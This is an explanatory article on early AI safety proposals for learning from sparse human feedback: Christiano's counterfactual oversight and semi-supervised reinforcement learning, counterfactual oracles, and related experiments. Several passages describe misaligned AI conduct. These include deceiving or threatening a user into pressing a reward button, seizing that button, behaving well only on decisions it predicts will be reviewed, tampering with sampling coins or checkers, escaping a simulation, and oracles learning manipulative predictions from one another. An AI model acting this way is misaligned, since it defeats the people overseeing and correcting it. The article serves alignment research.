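# Sparse human feedback and semi-supervised reward learning in early AI safety, 2015 to 2016

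## What goes wrong when careful human evaluation is too expensive to give often?

Sparse human feedback is a way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which people evaluate only a small share of what a system does, and the system has to learn from those evaluations how to behave the rest of the time. It is needed for tasks that no simple program can score. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, which a few lines of code can detect, but a person may need hours to judge whether a party plan written by an AI system is any good.

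In 2015 and 2016 a few researchers, chiefly the computer scientist Paul Christiano, took up this problem as part of AI safety. They asked how to train a capable system when a trustworthy evaluation takes so long that people can give one only rarely. In counterfactual oversight, one of Christiano's two proposals, people evaluate a small random sample of a system's decisions and train it on those. In the other, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system sees its score on only some attempts but has to do well on all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) then listed an objective too expensive to evaluate frequently among the sources of accidents in machine learning. The problem is usually called scalable oversight, but the meaning of that term has since changed. On the discussion forum LessWrong, the reference page *Scalable Oversight* now uses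 it to mean supervising AI systems reliably even as they become smarter than humans.

### Agents, rewards and labels

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a program that plays a game or a robot that picks up boxes. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, so training an agent means changing its policy. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game, one grasp or one party plan. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase.

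In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. It isn't shown the right action. The goal is to find the policy π that maximizes the expected reward E[R(τ)], where τ is an episode produced by π and R(τ) is the reward for that episode.

In *supervised learning*, a system learns from examples that come with answers, called *labels*. A system shown thousands of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", for example, learns to predict the label for new photographs. For an agent, a label is somebody's evaluation of a decision or a whole episode.

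*Semi-supervised learning* uses a few labelled examples and a much larger number of unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples can help because they have structure. If a set of photographs falls into two clear clusters, for example, a few labels may be enough to name both. The method assumes that this structure relates to the labels in a particular way, and when that assumption is false, using the unlabelled examples can give worse results than ignoring them.

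The *overseer* is the person or group that evaluates the agent, perhaps with help from machines. The *ground truth evaluation* is the careful, expensive assessment that the designers trust most. A *proxy* is a signal that is easier to obtain and usually, but not always, agrees with the ground truth evaluation.

### The price of a careful evaluation

An example from Arbital's copy of *Scalable AI control*, an essay by Christiano, shows where expensive evaluation becomes a problem. A user has a button that controls an agent's reward. The user asks for things in ordinary language and presses the button whenever the agent succeeds. With luck, the agent learns to interpret the requests and satisfy them. One of the tasks in the essay is planning a party.

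Suppose a conscientious user takes three hours to judge one party plan, checking prices, ringing the venue and comparing the menu with the guest list, and the agent needs a million episodes of practice. These round figures are illustrative. Evaluating every plan would take 3 million hours, or 1,500 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Evaluating only 0.1% of the plans would take 3,000 hours, or one and a half person-years, which a company could pay for. But the other 999,000 episodes would have no reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't learn from an episode whose reward is missing.

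One easy response is to reward a proxy for careful evaluation. The user could glance at every plan for ten seconds and press the button if it looks fine. A million glances take about 2,800 hours, nearly the same as spending three hours on every thousandth plan, and every episode gets a reward. This may work well for a while, because a clumsy agent's bad plans mostly look bad. But training strengthens whatever earns the reward, and a plan that looks good but has an impossible budget earns it as surely as a good plan does. Early agreement between the glance and the careful check is therefore weak evidence that they will keep agreeing as the agent improves, since training selects later plans for passing the glance.

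The other option is to throw away the unevaluated episodes and train only on the thousand that were carefully evaluated. Every reward then comes from a careful evaluation, but the agent has a thousand attempts to learn from instead of a million. How much that hurts depends on the task, though results for the computer game Tetris give some idea. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) compared the published results of several learning programs. The strongest, a genetic algorithm, learned almost nothing in its first 500 games and took 3,000 to reach its peak of 586,103 cleared lines per game. Another needed 5,000 games to peak. Both needed far more than a thousand labelled games, and party planning is a much more complex task than Tetris.

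### What earlier systems asked of their trainers

Before 2015, Knox and Stone had already built TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a framework in which a person watches an agent on a screen and presses one key to reward good behavior and another to punish bad behavior. They recruited nine people to train agents at Tetris and nineteen to train agents at Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of real training.

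The agent uses the key presses to build a model of the trainer that predicts how much approval each action would receive in each situation, instead of feeding them straight into reinforcement learning. At every step, the program checks for a key press and, if there was one, compares it with the prediction and corrects the model. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future rewards, because a trainer who presses "good" has presumably already thought about where the action leads. In Mountain Car, the agent makes a decision about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

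When the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged instead of recording a reward of zero, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. An agent that sees its reward only occasionally must likewise distinguish an episode that went badly from one that nobody looked at.

In Tetris, TAMER agents improved very quickly and then stopped improving. By the third game they cleared about 66 lines on average, while the genetic algorithm was still clearing almost none. Most trainers gave up by the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better. The best automatic methods went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines. With nine trainers the averages are rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

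TAMER required the trainer's undivided attention for a quarter of an hour and a quick judgement every few seconds, but no skill at the task. A trainer who could not have steered the car could still see whether it was gaining height, and the four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. But the framework does not accommodate a three-hour evaluation. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results to future work, and planning a party involves both.

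The method in *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) needed much less of the human's time. A robot hand had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal, without seeing it. The program described each grasp by the forces at the fingertips and kept a *reward model*, a learned predictor of the human expert's ratings. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. After each batch of 15 grasps, the program picked the grasp whose rating would be most useful to know. If the model's uncertainty about that grasp was large compared with the ordinary noise in human ratings, the robot repeated the grasp in front of the expert, who rated it on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. Otherwise the program didn't ask for a rating. The reward model supplied the reward for every grasp, rated or not.

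Letting the learner choose which cases to have labelled in this way is called *active learning*. In three trials of 150 grasps each, the robot learned a good grasp with only 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial took more ratings because a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find a new way to hold the box. The robot then learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the ratings from the first trial. In a diagram, Daniel and colleagues placed their method between learning with a ready-made reward and learning in which the expert rates everything. They labelled it "Semi Supervised Reward Learning", two years before the 2016 discussions of semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

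For comparison, they also wrote a proxy reward by hand that aimed at a certain total force across the fingers. With it, the robot learned to lift the box fairly reliably but did not keep it in its original orientation, which the expert cared about and the reward did not measure. This is a much milder version of the problem with the ten-second glance.

This method would be hard to apply to the million party plans. It needs a short description of each outcome that captures what the expert cares about, and Daniel and colleagues assumed that the designer already had one. Fingertip forces are enough to describe a grasp, but nobody knows what the description of a party should include. The expert also has to stay available throughout, because the early grasps are poor and a model fitted only to them could not reliably rate good ones. There is also a limit to how rarely the program can ask for ratings.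 In simulation, a modest increase in the uncertainty needed to trigger a question halved the number of ratings and moderately reduced performance, but with a much larger increase the agent failed to learn. Across the three robot trials, the expert rated one grasp in ten. At that rate, a million episodes with three-hour evaluations would still take 150 person-years to evaluate, though the fraction might well fall over a longer run.

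### Techniques that keep working as learners improve

In 2015, Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), a record of his conversation with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He published his ideas on a blog funded partly by a Future of Life Institute grant, and its index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 essays. By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what we want, which most researchers now call alignment. His more precise goal was for AI systems to serve human values as well as they serve any other goal, or as nearly so as possible. He thought they might fall short if the most capable systems turned out to be those that pursue simple proxies for what we really want.

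Christiano did not think such a gap existed yet, so to work on it in advance he looked for *scalable* techniques, meaning ones that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. A technique that researchers must keep reinventing to match each advance is not scalable. Christiano added that a technique scales only relative to some kind of progress, and he had in mind ordinary kinds, such as faster computers and better optimisation. For reinforcement learning, he proposed imagining a learner so good that it simply chooses whatever output earns the highest reward, and asking whether the technique still works.

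Training an agent with a reward button, which the user presses when satisfied, works less well as the agent becomes more capable. The method would have been fine in 2015, though nobody could then build an agent clever enough to make it worthwhile. Once an agent plans parties better than the user does, the button rewards plans that look good to the user, whether or not the parties would be good. And because the agent is trained to get the button pressed, not to satisfy the user, a sufficiently capable one may manipulate, deceive or threaten the user into pressing it. A later essay, *Reward button alignment*, predicts that such a system would eventually seize the button for itself. The same agent would apply its full planning ability to any goal of its own, such as throwing the most profitable party, so each gain in ability widens the gap between how well it pursues its own goals and how well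 it serves the user.

Christiano's other example is imitation. A model is trained on recordings of an expert driver's actions and the car's sensor readings to predict what the expert would do next, and its predictions drive the car. Even if the car drives tolerably well, it will never drive much better than the expert, however good the learning becomes. A human takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, for example, and the model will reproduce that delay even though the machinery doesn't require it. A system that learned from the goals of driving (arriving quickly, smoothly and without a crash) could do better. Christiano counted this as a failure to scale too, because the car falls behind cars built by other methods, even though it doesn't turn against anyone.

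His thought experiment assumes that reinforcement learning will stay dominant, which he called plausible though unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he called implausible. He guessed that doing nothing would turn out fine. He made these pessimistic assumptions to find useful problems, much as a car company plans for crashes it does not expect.

A harder objection is that work on the methods of 2015 might be useless for later ones, just as work on controlling the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades would do little good today. In Arbital's copy of *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano replies that research on controlling expert systems still seemed a better use of those years than an equal head start on foundational questions. Given what was known at the time, he considered 10% a pessimistic estimate of the chance that such systems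 would scale far past human level, and he thought even 10% was enough to matter a great deal. He thought some extra work later could easily make up for losing a ten-year head start on foundations. These judgements about counterfactual history are hard to check. He also wanted techniques that researchers could try on existing learners because experiments complement theory.

The reward button's two failures don't involve the user's time, but that time matters to the same test. Christiano was content with a technique that makes a system 1% harder to deploy, or that needs a fixed amount of work for each new problem. Careful evaluation of every episode doesn't meet that standard, because the hours grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Even evaluating a fixed 0.1% of episodes takes ten times as many hours when the agent trains for ten million episodes instead of one million. To scale, a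 method would have to get more out of each evaluation as the agent improves.

*Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), the slides for a talk, explicitly requires the aligned version of an AI system to be nearly as efficient as the ordinary version, because otherwise developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. A developer who can train on a million quick evaluations with the same effort as a thousand careful ones already faces that incentive, and the agent trained on quick evaluations will look better to anyone who evaluates it quickly.

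## How was counterfactual oversight supposed to work, and what did it guarantee?

In counterfactual oversight, the system always acts on its prediction of what its overseer would say, and it learns to make those predictions from the overseer's answers on a small random sample of cases. Christiano hoped this would keep the quality of careful evaluation without taking so many hours of the overseer's time.

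Christiano described the mechanism in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay copied on Arbital that begins with machines that trade assets, run heavy equipment or make war. People usually distinguish between machines that run without supervision, machines that do what a person tells them to, and machines that act while a person watches and overrides them when necessary. Christiano added a fourth kind, which does what a person would have told it to do if asked.

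### The coin and the prediction

Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that rarely comes up heads (one time in 100,000 in Christiano's example). If it comes up heads, the system sends a person the relevant context and asks for feedback, which may arrive long after the decision. Otherwise, it asks nobody. In both cases, it predicts the feedback the person would give if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction as if it were the person's real answer. When a real answer arrives, the learning algorithm uses it to correct later predictions.

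The coin therefore doesn't affect what the system does in the current case, only whether anyone finds out how good its prediction was.

At three hours a case, one reviewer can handle about 670 cases a year. If one decision in 100,000 is reviewed, that covers a system making 67 million decisions a year. The reviewer has time to think, so the system learns to predict a considered judgement instead of a hurried one. Christiano thought reviews could be rare enough for a whole group, or even an electorate, to act as the overseer.

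He wanted a person involved because simple rules go wrong. A trading program that buys whatever it predicts will cost more tomorrow may buy an asset that the authorities have frozen, or one that is legal but unethical to own. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, but a person reviewing the purchase would object, and a good enough model would predict the objection.

Christiano gave two reasons to keep the probability of consulting a human above zero, even with a very good predictor. First, a person who is almost never consulted will forget how to do the job, but reviewing a few decisions a day for thousands of machines will keep them in practice. Second, the predictor needs data. A sophisticated system could get by with little, since anyone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what that person thinks of a plan to drop them. A weaker system might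 need regular consultation, but many similar machines could share the answers.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the project. Its grant record, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists a recommended $50,000 with Christiano as primary investigator. Kumar's *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (2016) traced the grant programme's money to Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Christiano's project summary named two problems to solve. The system must not do harm by mispredicting the operator, and the operator must be able to give meaningful oversight in domains too complex for a person to reason about unaided.

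### Why a random sample is enough for the average

The guarantee comes from a later essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which links back to the earlier one. (Arbital's copies of both are undated.) In supervised learning, engineers usually collect and label data, train a system on them and deploy it. Conditions may then change from those in the training data, or the system may have learned a pattern that held in those data only by accident.

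In counterfactual oversight, training continues after deployment. After the system makes each decision, a random draw determines whether that case is used for training. Christiano argued that if the learner can't predict the draw, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the others, so a learner that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the rest.

He gave the argument in words, and the algebra behind it is short. Let ℓₜ be the *loss* on decision t, a number from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as bad as possible) that the overseer's careful evaluation would assign, whether or not anybody carries it out. Let cₜ be 1 if the coin comes up heads for that decision and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of heads. If the coin is independent of everything that went into the decision and its evaluation, then

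E[cₜ ℓₜ] = p · E[ℓₜ].

Over T decisions, the expected total loss on the labelled decisions is p times the expected total loss on all of them. Dividing the labelled total by pT, the expected number of labels, therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss. The argument applies to each decision separately, so it still holds if the learner or the world changes along the way. It also applies to any kind of learner.

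The precision of the estimate depends on the number of labels. If a system fails on 20% of its decisions, labeling 100 randomly chosen decisions will typically give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, whether the system made ten thousand decisions or ten billion.

An accurate estimate doesn't by itself make the system any good. For that, the relevant quantity is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss that some fixed comparison policy would have had on the same cases. The same algebra applies to it, so the expected regret on labelled decisions is p times the expected regret on all decisions. The theory of online learning, which studies learners that improve while they work, supplies algorithms whose regret over n cases is at most B√n, where B depends on how many policies the learner has to choose from. A learner that trains on n = pT labelled decisions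 then has

total regret ≤ B√n / p, and average regret per decision ≤ B√n / (pT) = B/√n.

The sampling rate no longer appears in the average. Suppose the learner is choosing among 1,000 candidate policies, and each label shows how all of them would have done, as it does when the overseer gives the right answer. A standard algorithm then has B of about 1.9. Its average loss is at most 0.19 above that of the best candidate after 100 labels, and at most 0.019 above after 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and a learner that starts with useful knowledge should do much better.

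This does much to solve the problem of reviewing hours growing with the number of episodes. Ten thousand labels give the same average quality over a billion decisions as over a hundred million, so the designers can lower the sampling rate as the system makes more decisions. Total loss still grows with the number of decisions. Proofs of the √n bound also need mathematical conditions that large neural networks don't meet, so for those systems the regret bound is only a reasonable expectation. The estimate of average loss doesn't depend on those conditions.

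The guarantee depends on random selection. By September 2016 Christiano was describing to Kumar a version in which people evaluate the most informative decisions. The average loss on those decisions is not a fair estimate for the rest unless someone corrects for how they were selected.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano wrote that the solution is overkill in most cases, and that he would be surprised if researchers ever really needed cryptographic random numbers to choose their training cases. He wanted to know whether there is a nearly airtight method that adds little overhead, because its existence would suggest that people will find some workable method even when systems become very powerful. Thinking it through also changed his earlier expectation that human training could only give a powerful system auxiliary information and could not define what the system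 ought to do.

### Failures too rare for the sample

If reviewers label a random 0.001% of ten million decisions, they label about 100. If one decision in 10,000 is a serious failure, the system fails about 1,000 times, but there is only about a 1% chance that the reviewers see even one failure. If all 100 labelled decisions are acceptable, the reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, which would still permit 300,000 failures in ten million decisions.

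Catching a failure takes far more labels. The chance that n random labels miss every failure is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. At three hours each, that is 90,000 hours, or 45 person-years. Reviewers could collect the labels by labelling 0.3% of the ten million decisions. At 0.001%, they would need three billion decisions, and the system would fail about 300,000 times in the meantime. A single labelled failure also might not teach the system to avoid the next one.

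None of this contradicts the guarantee, which covers only average loss. A thousand failures in ten million decisions add at most 0.0001 to the average, and an estimate from 100 labels is much too imprecise to detect that. This hardly matters if the failures are bad party plans. But if the system operates heavy machinery and a failure crushes someone, the average is the wrong measure, or at least the maximum loss has to be set far above 1. The regret bound then grows by the same factor and stops being useful.

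### Low stakes and catastrophes

Christiano later used this limit to define low stakes. In his essay *Low Stakes Alignment*, a situation is low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior counts over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A system that can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training is not in a low-stakes situation, even if its ordinary errors are small.

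In the formal version, the bound ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the expected outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The latency k is the number of decisions between collecting data and deploying a model trained on them. The goal is to fall short of a well-aligned system by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T), in total over T decisions.

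If we ignore the constant and assume that no decision can gain or lose more than $10, a system that retrains after every decision has a shortfall of about $32,000 over ten million decisions, or a third of a cent per decision. With a lag of 1,000 decisions, the shortfall is $32 million, or $3.20 per decision. Christiano's derivation assumes an exact evaluation of every decision. If only one decision in 100,000 is labeled, the no-lag figure rises about 316-fold under the regret argument, to roughly $1 per decision. That may be tolerable when the stake is $10, but with a stake of $10 million the same formula allows an average shortfall of $1 million per decision, so it offers no real protection.

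Low stakes don't make a situation safe. Christiano described a world with so many safeguards that every large change happens in thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the individual steps, things can still gradually go badly wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the steps doesn't help, because the reviewers approve those too.

Christiano had already addressed the opposite case in *Learning with Catastrophes*, dated 28 May 2016. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Labels on real decisions come too late to prevent such events, so Christiano moved the labelling to before the agent meets the real environment. At that stage, its trainers may show a judge any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones,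 and ask whether it is catastrophic. The agent can't ask the judge while it is working, because nobody has time to answer.

If the judge could answer unlimited questions, the solution would be to search all possible environments before each episode for one in which the agent does something catastrophic, add what happened there to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds nothing. There are too many possible environments for this, so Christiano instead proposes *adversarial training*, in which a second program acts as the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The agent goes on to a real episode only after N of these games in a row without a catastrophe.

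He said that the approach has serious problems and that he didn't think it could work on its own. It also brings back the burden of evaluation. If the judge takes three hours over each game and N is 100, every real episode requires 300 hours of judging, though spotting a catastrophe is probably quicker than grading a whole plan. A commenter on the essay pointed out a difficulty in the definition too, which is that a judge who looks only at outcomes will always find some environment that produces a catastrophe whatever the agent does, so the judge has to assess the agent's decisions. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post on the same problem, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes and describes them as very tricky to meet. One is a training phase in which failures do no harm, which an agent would violate by escaping from its simulation.

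### Leaky coins and late answers

The guarantee fails if the learner can tell which decisions people will label. A learner that could predict the coin flips could do excellent work on the one decision in 100,000 that people label and arbitrarily bad work on the rest, and its estimated loss would be zero. This can happen even with a well-made coin. For example, if the software gathers extra context before the system acts whenever the coin comes up heads, the system can learn to recognise the extra context.

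*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes drawing the random number after the system has decided. *Human in counterfactual loop* draws it first, which works as long as no information about it reaches the predictor. Drawing it after the decision is safer because there is no result to leak beforehand.

Tampering is a harder problem, because a capable system might alter the program that flips the coin or the records of what the reviewers said, and making the coin unpredictable doesn't prevent that. Christiano replied that every kind of oversight depends on the system's cooperation, so designers must either make it impossible for the system to exclude people or, more likely, make sure that it has no motive to. He considered the predictor one of many possible points of failure, along with the communication channel and the code that responds to the human's judgement. He also thought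 that oversight that took little human effort could help, because reviewers could then examine detailed plans, including plans that would exclude them. His reply seems right as a comparison with other methods of supervision, but it leaves open how to remove the motive.

People may also behave oddly when a very unlikely event happens. *Humans Get Different Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, raises this problem for AI safety schemes that rely on such events. Someone who sees a one-in-a-billion event may reasonably conclude that their picture of the world is wrong, and the system can then learn little from their behavior about ordinary cases. The post suggests using probabilities of around one in a hundred, which people take seriously and plan for. The problem is smaller for Christiano's reviewers. Each decision has only a slight chance of review, but with millions of decisions, a reviewer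 receives cases every day and has no reason to find any of them strange.

Late answers don't hold up the system, because it acts on its prediction. Their only drawback is that the system may repeat a mistake until the correction arrives. If it makes one decision a second, a three-hour review lets 10,800 more decisions go by. But if one decision in 100,000 is sampled for labeling, the average gap between labels is about 28 hours, far longer than the review. Raising the sampling rate is therefore the first step towards faster correction.

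### When the prediction is wrong

The system acts only on predictions of the person's feedback, so its decisions can be no better than those predictions. Christiano conceded that nobody can promise a good enough predictor for every domain. He argued that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, because it is predicting a human, so good enough predictors will certainly exist by the time AI systems reach broadly human level. This argument does not cover systems that are better than people at acting in some domain but worse at understanding what people want.

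Christiano argued in *Human in counterfactual loop* that, with a strong predictor, every failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that human oversight would also have allowed. A weak predictor will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. Christiano's defence of the weak case is that these are errors of judgement and don't come from preferences that differ from the overseer's. That is some reassurance, but the mistakes could still hurt people.

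Christiano also proposed a test in which people would think at length about the recorded circumstances of some decisions, to see whether the machine or a person deciding at normal speed better predicted their eventual verdict. The machine might do better in hurried or emotional situations, even with a poor general understanding of people. He thought that if an autonomous weapon passed this test, counterfactual oversight would be a legitimate response to the most common worries about human rights violations. He was more concerned that such weapons might make killing much cheaper and less risky for the side using them.

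### Counterfactual oracles

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a very similar design for a different problem. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions but can still influence the world through its answers. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could announce that a company will fail and turn out to be right because the announcement scared off investors. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assumed, pessimistically, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from its confinement.

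Their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure event* occurs. The answer then goes to an automatic checker, which waits to see what happens in the world and scores the prediction. At all other times the oracle receives zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Write F for the quantity in question, o for the oracle's answer, and I for a number that is 1 when the erasure event E occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The reward is

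R = I · S(F, o),

where S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Only erased cases count, so the best answer is o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer earns nothing extra, because in the cases that count there is nobody to manipulate.

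Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on 26 fictional companies with a small neural network as the oracle. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did see it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle had predicted. The oracle's error fell to zero on erased cases but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the oracle predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A self-fulfilling prediction would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment mostly confirms the algebra, since a formula set the profits.

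Later work supported the claim about the incentive. In the causal diagram of the design in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it. In the version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasure events occur only in the model the system uses for planning. Christiano asked in 2019 whether the oracle needed a reward at all, and Armstrong replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that it didn't. A plain predictor can forecast the next observation assuming an erasure has happened. Comparing that forecast with one made without the assumption also shows how much influence a prediction could have.

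The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates Armstrong's design with Christiano's. An erasure event means that the random draw has picked this case for training, and counterfactual oversight is a counterfactual oracle that is asked what a human would say. The post criticizes Christiano's essay for never mentioning oracles, which made the connection hard to find.

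In the comments, one reader could find nothing about imitating humans in the essay that the post cited, and the writer explained that the idea was in *Human in counterfactual loop*. The reader concluded that "human imitation" can mean either a system that behaves like a person or a system that contains a model of a person and follows the model's instructions. The second kind of system may be far more capable than the person it models. "Counterfactual oversight" is a training procedure, and "a counterfactual oracle" usually means the system it produces.

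The post is right about the coin, but the labels can differ in an important way. The system's output must not influence whoever produces the label. *Human in counterfactual loop* can meet this requirement if the person gives instructions without seeing what the system proposes. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, however, the evaluator has to look at the learner's decisions to rate them. A system can then earn a high rating with a decision that merely impresses the evaluator, as with the reward button. Random sampling doesn't expose this, because the sampled decisions impress the evaluator too.

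In another forum discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter feared that if erasures are very rare, the oracle would never learn anything, because nearly all of its experience would consist of misleading zero rewards. With the rule −(F − o)², zero is the highest possible score, so a naive learner would treat every published answer as perfect. Another commenter suggested skipping the update whenever nothing is erased, as Knox and Stone's program did when the trainer pressed no key. The first commenter agreed that this would work, but thought the whole scheme amounted to training a model in a sandbox and then freezing it, which is nothing new. The reply quoted Christiano's sampling argument, because a model that keeps learning from a random sample, unlike a frozen one, can adjust when the world changes.

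Running several oracles at once creates another problem. Suppose two investment firms each run one, with separate coins. When the first firm's coin erases an answer, the second firm's prediction usually still goes out and moves the market, so the first oracle learns about a world that the second has influenced. If each coin erases one answer in 100, both answers are erased only once in 10,000 times. A commenter on the post that equates the two designs noted that the oracles could end up learning manipulative predictions from each other unless their owners agreed to share one source of randomness. Armstrong and O'Rourke had given a related warning that, after an erasure, nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate the second one's answer.

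The most basic disagreement on that post was about the checker. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the score, and a capable enough system might tamper with the machine. The post's writer replied that a simple comparison of two numbers, one of them produced before anybody sees the oracle's output, is much harder to attack than a human judge, but came to accept that this wasn't enough. Training would have to produce a system that tries to match the label while ignoring any influence it might have over the label, which the writer called a rather unnatural kind of agent. A system that only minimizes its error score would behave identically on every labelled case until it found a way to tamper, so nobody could tell the two apart using labels collected before then, however many there were.

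## What did semi-supervised reinforcement learning ask of an agent?

If people review one decision in 100,000, a system under counterfactual oversight has no label for the other 99,999, though it has a full record of what it did each time and what happened next. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Christiano described in an essay published on 6 May 2016, the agent has to learn from those records too. The essay credits the Future of Life Institute grant programme that also funded counterfactual oversight.

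### Hidden rewards

The agent works through a long series of episodes. In a labelled episode it sees its reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In an unlabelled episode it still earns a reward but doesn't see it. If τᵢ is the record of episode i, the agent sees every τᵢ but only some of the rewards R(τᵢ), and it must maximize the sum of R(τᵢ) over all episodes.

A hidden reward is not a reward of zero, just as a TAMER trainer who presses no key is not giving a reward of zero. Later researchers named this kind of problem the monitored Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, consisting of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between situations. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and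 then leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

An agent that ignores the unlabelled episodes learns slowly. If it needs 10,000 labelled episodes and 1% of episodes have labels, it needs a million episodes in total. The challenge is to learn from the unlabelled episodes too, so that the total is close to 10,000.

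Christiano described two versions of the setting. In one, each episode has a fixed probability of getting a label. The random draw is the same as in counterfactual oversight and needs the same protection against leaks. In the other, the agent chooses which episodes to request feedback on, and it has to limit both its requests and its total training time.

### What a label costs

To compare agents that request feedback, Christiano suggested the score

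N + 1000F,

where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of those episodes on which the agent requested feedback. A lower score is better. The rule treats one request as costing as much as a thousand episodes of practice. It makes sense only for agents that have reached the same standard of performance, since an agent that gave up after one episode without asking anything would score 1.

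An agent that learns a task in 10,000 episodes and requests feedback on all of them scores 10,000 + 10,000,000 = 10,010,000. An agent that needs 50,000 episodes but requests feedback on only 500 scores 50,000 + 500,000 = 550,000, which is about 18 times better even though it practised five times as long. Cutting its requests from 500 to 400 would improve its score further, as long as that took fewer than 100,000 extra episodes.

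The factor of 1,000 is a choice that should depend on the task. It is about right for party planning if a computer takes ten seconds to write a plan and a person takes three hours to check it, since three hours is 1,080 times as long. But if a robot takes a minute over each grasp and a person can rate it in five seconds, a label counts as a twelfth of an episode. The agent that labels everything then scores about 10,800, and the one that uses few labels scores about 50,000. The two agents tie when a label counts as about 4.2 episodes.

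The score also quantifies the problem with a fixed labelling rate. An agent that always needs labels on 1% of its episodes scores N + 10N, so labels add ten times as much to the score as practice does, however long the agent trains. In a later essay, *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano wanted the share of resources used for alignment to fall towards zero as systems become more powerful.

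### What an agent can learn without seeing its reward

Christiano listed several candidate algorithms, which take different information from an unlabelled episode.

The most direct approach is to train an estimator that predicts the reward of a whole episode, like the reward model that Daniel and colleagues fitted to their expert's ratings of grasps. The estimator assigns a predicted reward R̂(τ) to each unlabelled episode, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the predictions, perhaps giving them less weight than real rewards. The agent learns from an unlabelled episode which behavior led to an outcome like those people rated highly, but the episode doesn't improve the estimator.

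A semi-supervised estimator also uses the unlabelled episodes to improve its predictions. It might sort 50,000 party plans into dinners, picnics and dances, then learn from 500 evaluations which kind people like. As with any semi-supervised learning, this can mislead the agent if the groups are unrelated to quality.

Another candidate estimates the reward for each step instead of for the whole episode. Suppose an agent plays a game in which it shoots ships, and it sees only a total score at the end of each labelled game. It scored 40 in a game where it shot a small ship and a large ship, and 20 in a game where it shot two small ships. If the total is a sum over steps, a small ship must be worth 10 and a large one 30. The agent can now work out that an unlabelled game with five small ships and one large one earned 80. It also knows which moments earned the points, so it can tell which actions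 to repeat. This is harder when the reward doesn't divide into steps. For example, a party with a good venue and a good menu may still be bad if the venue has no kitchen.

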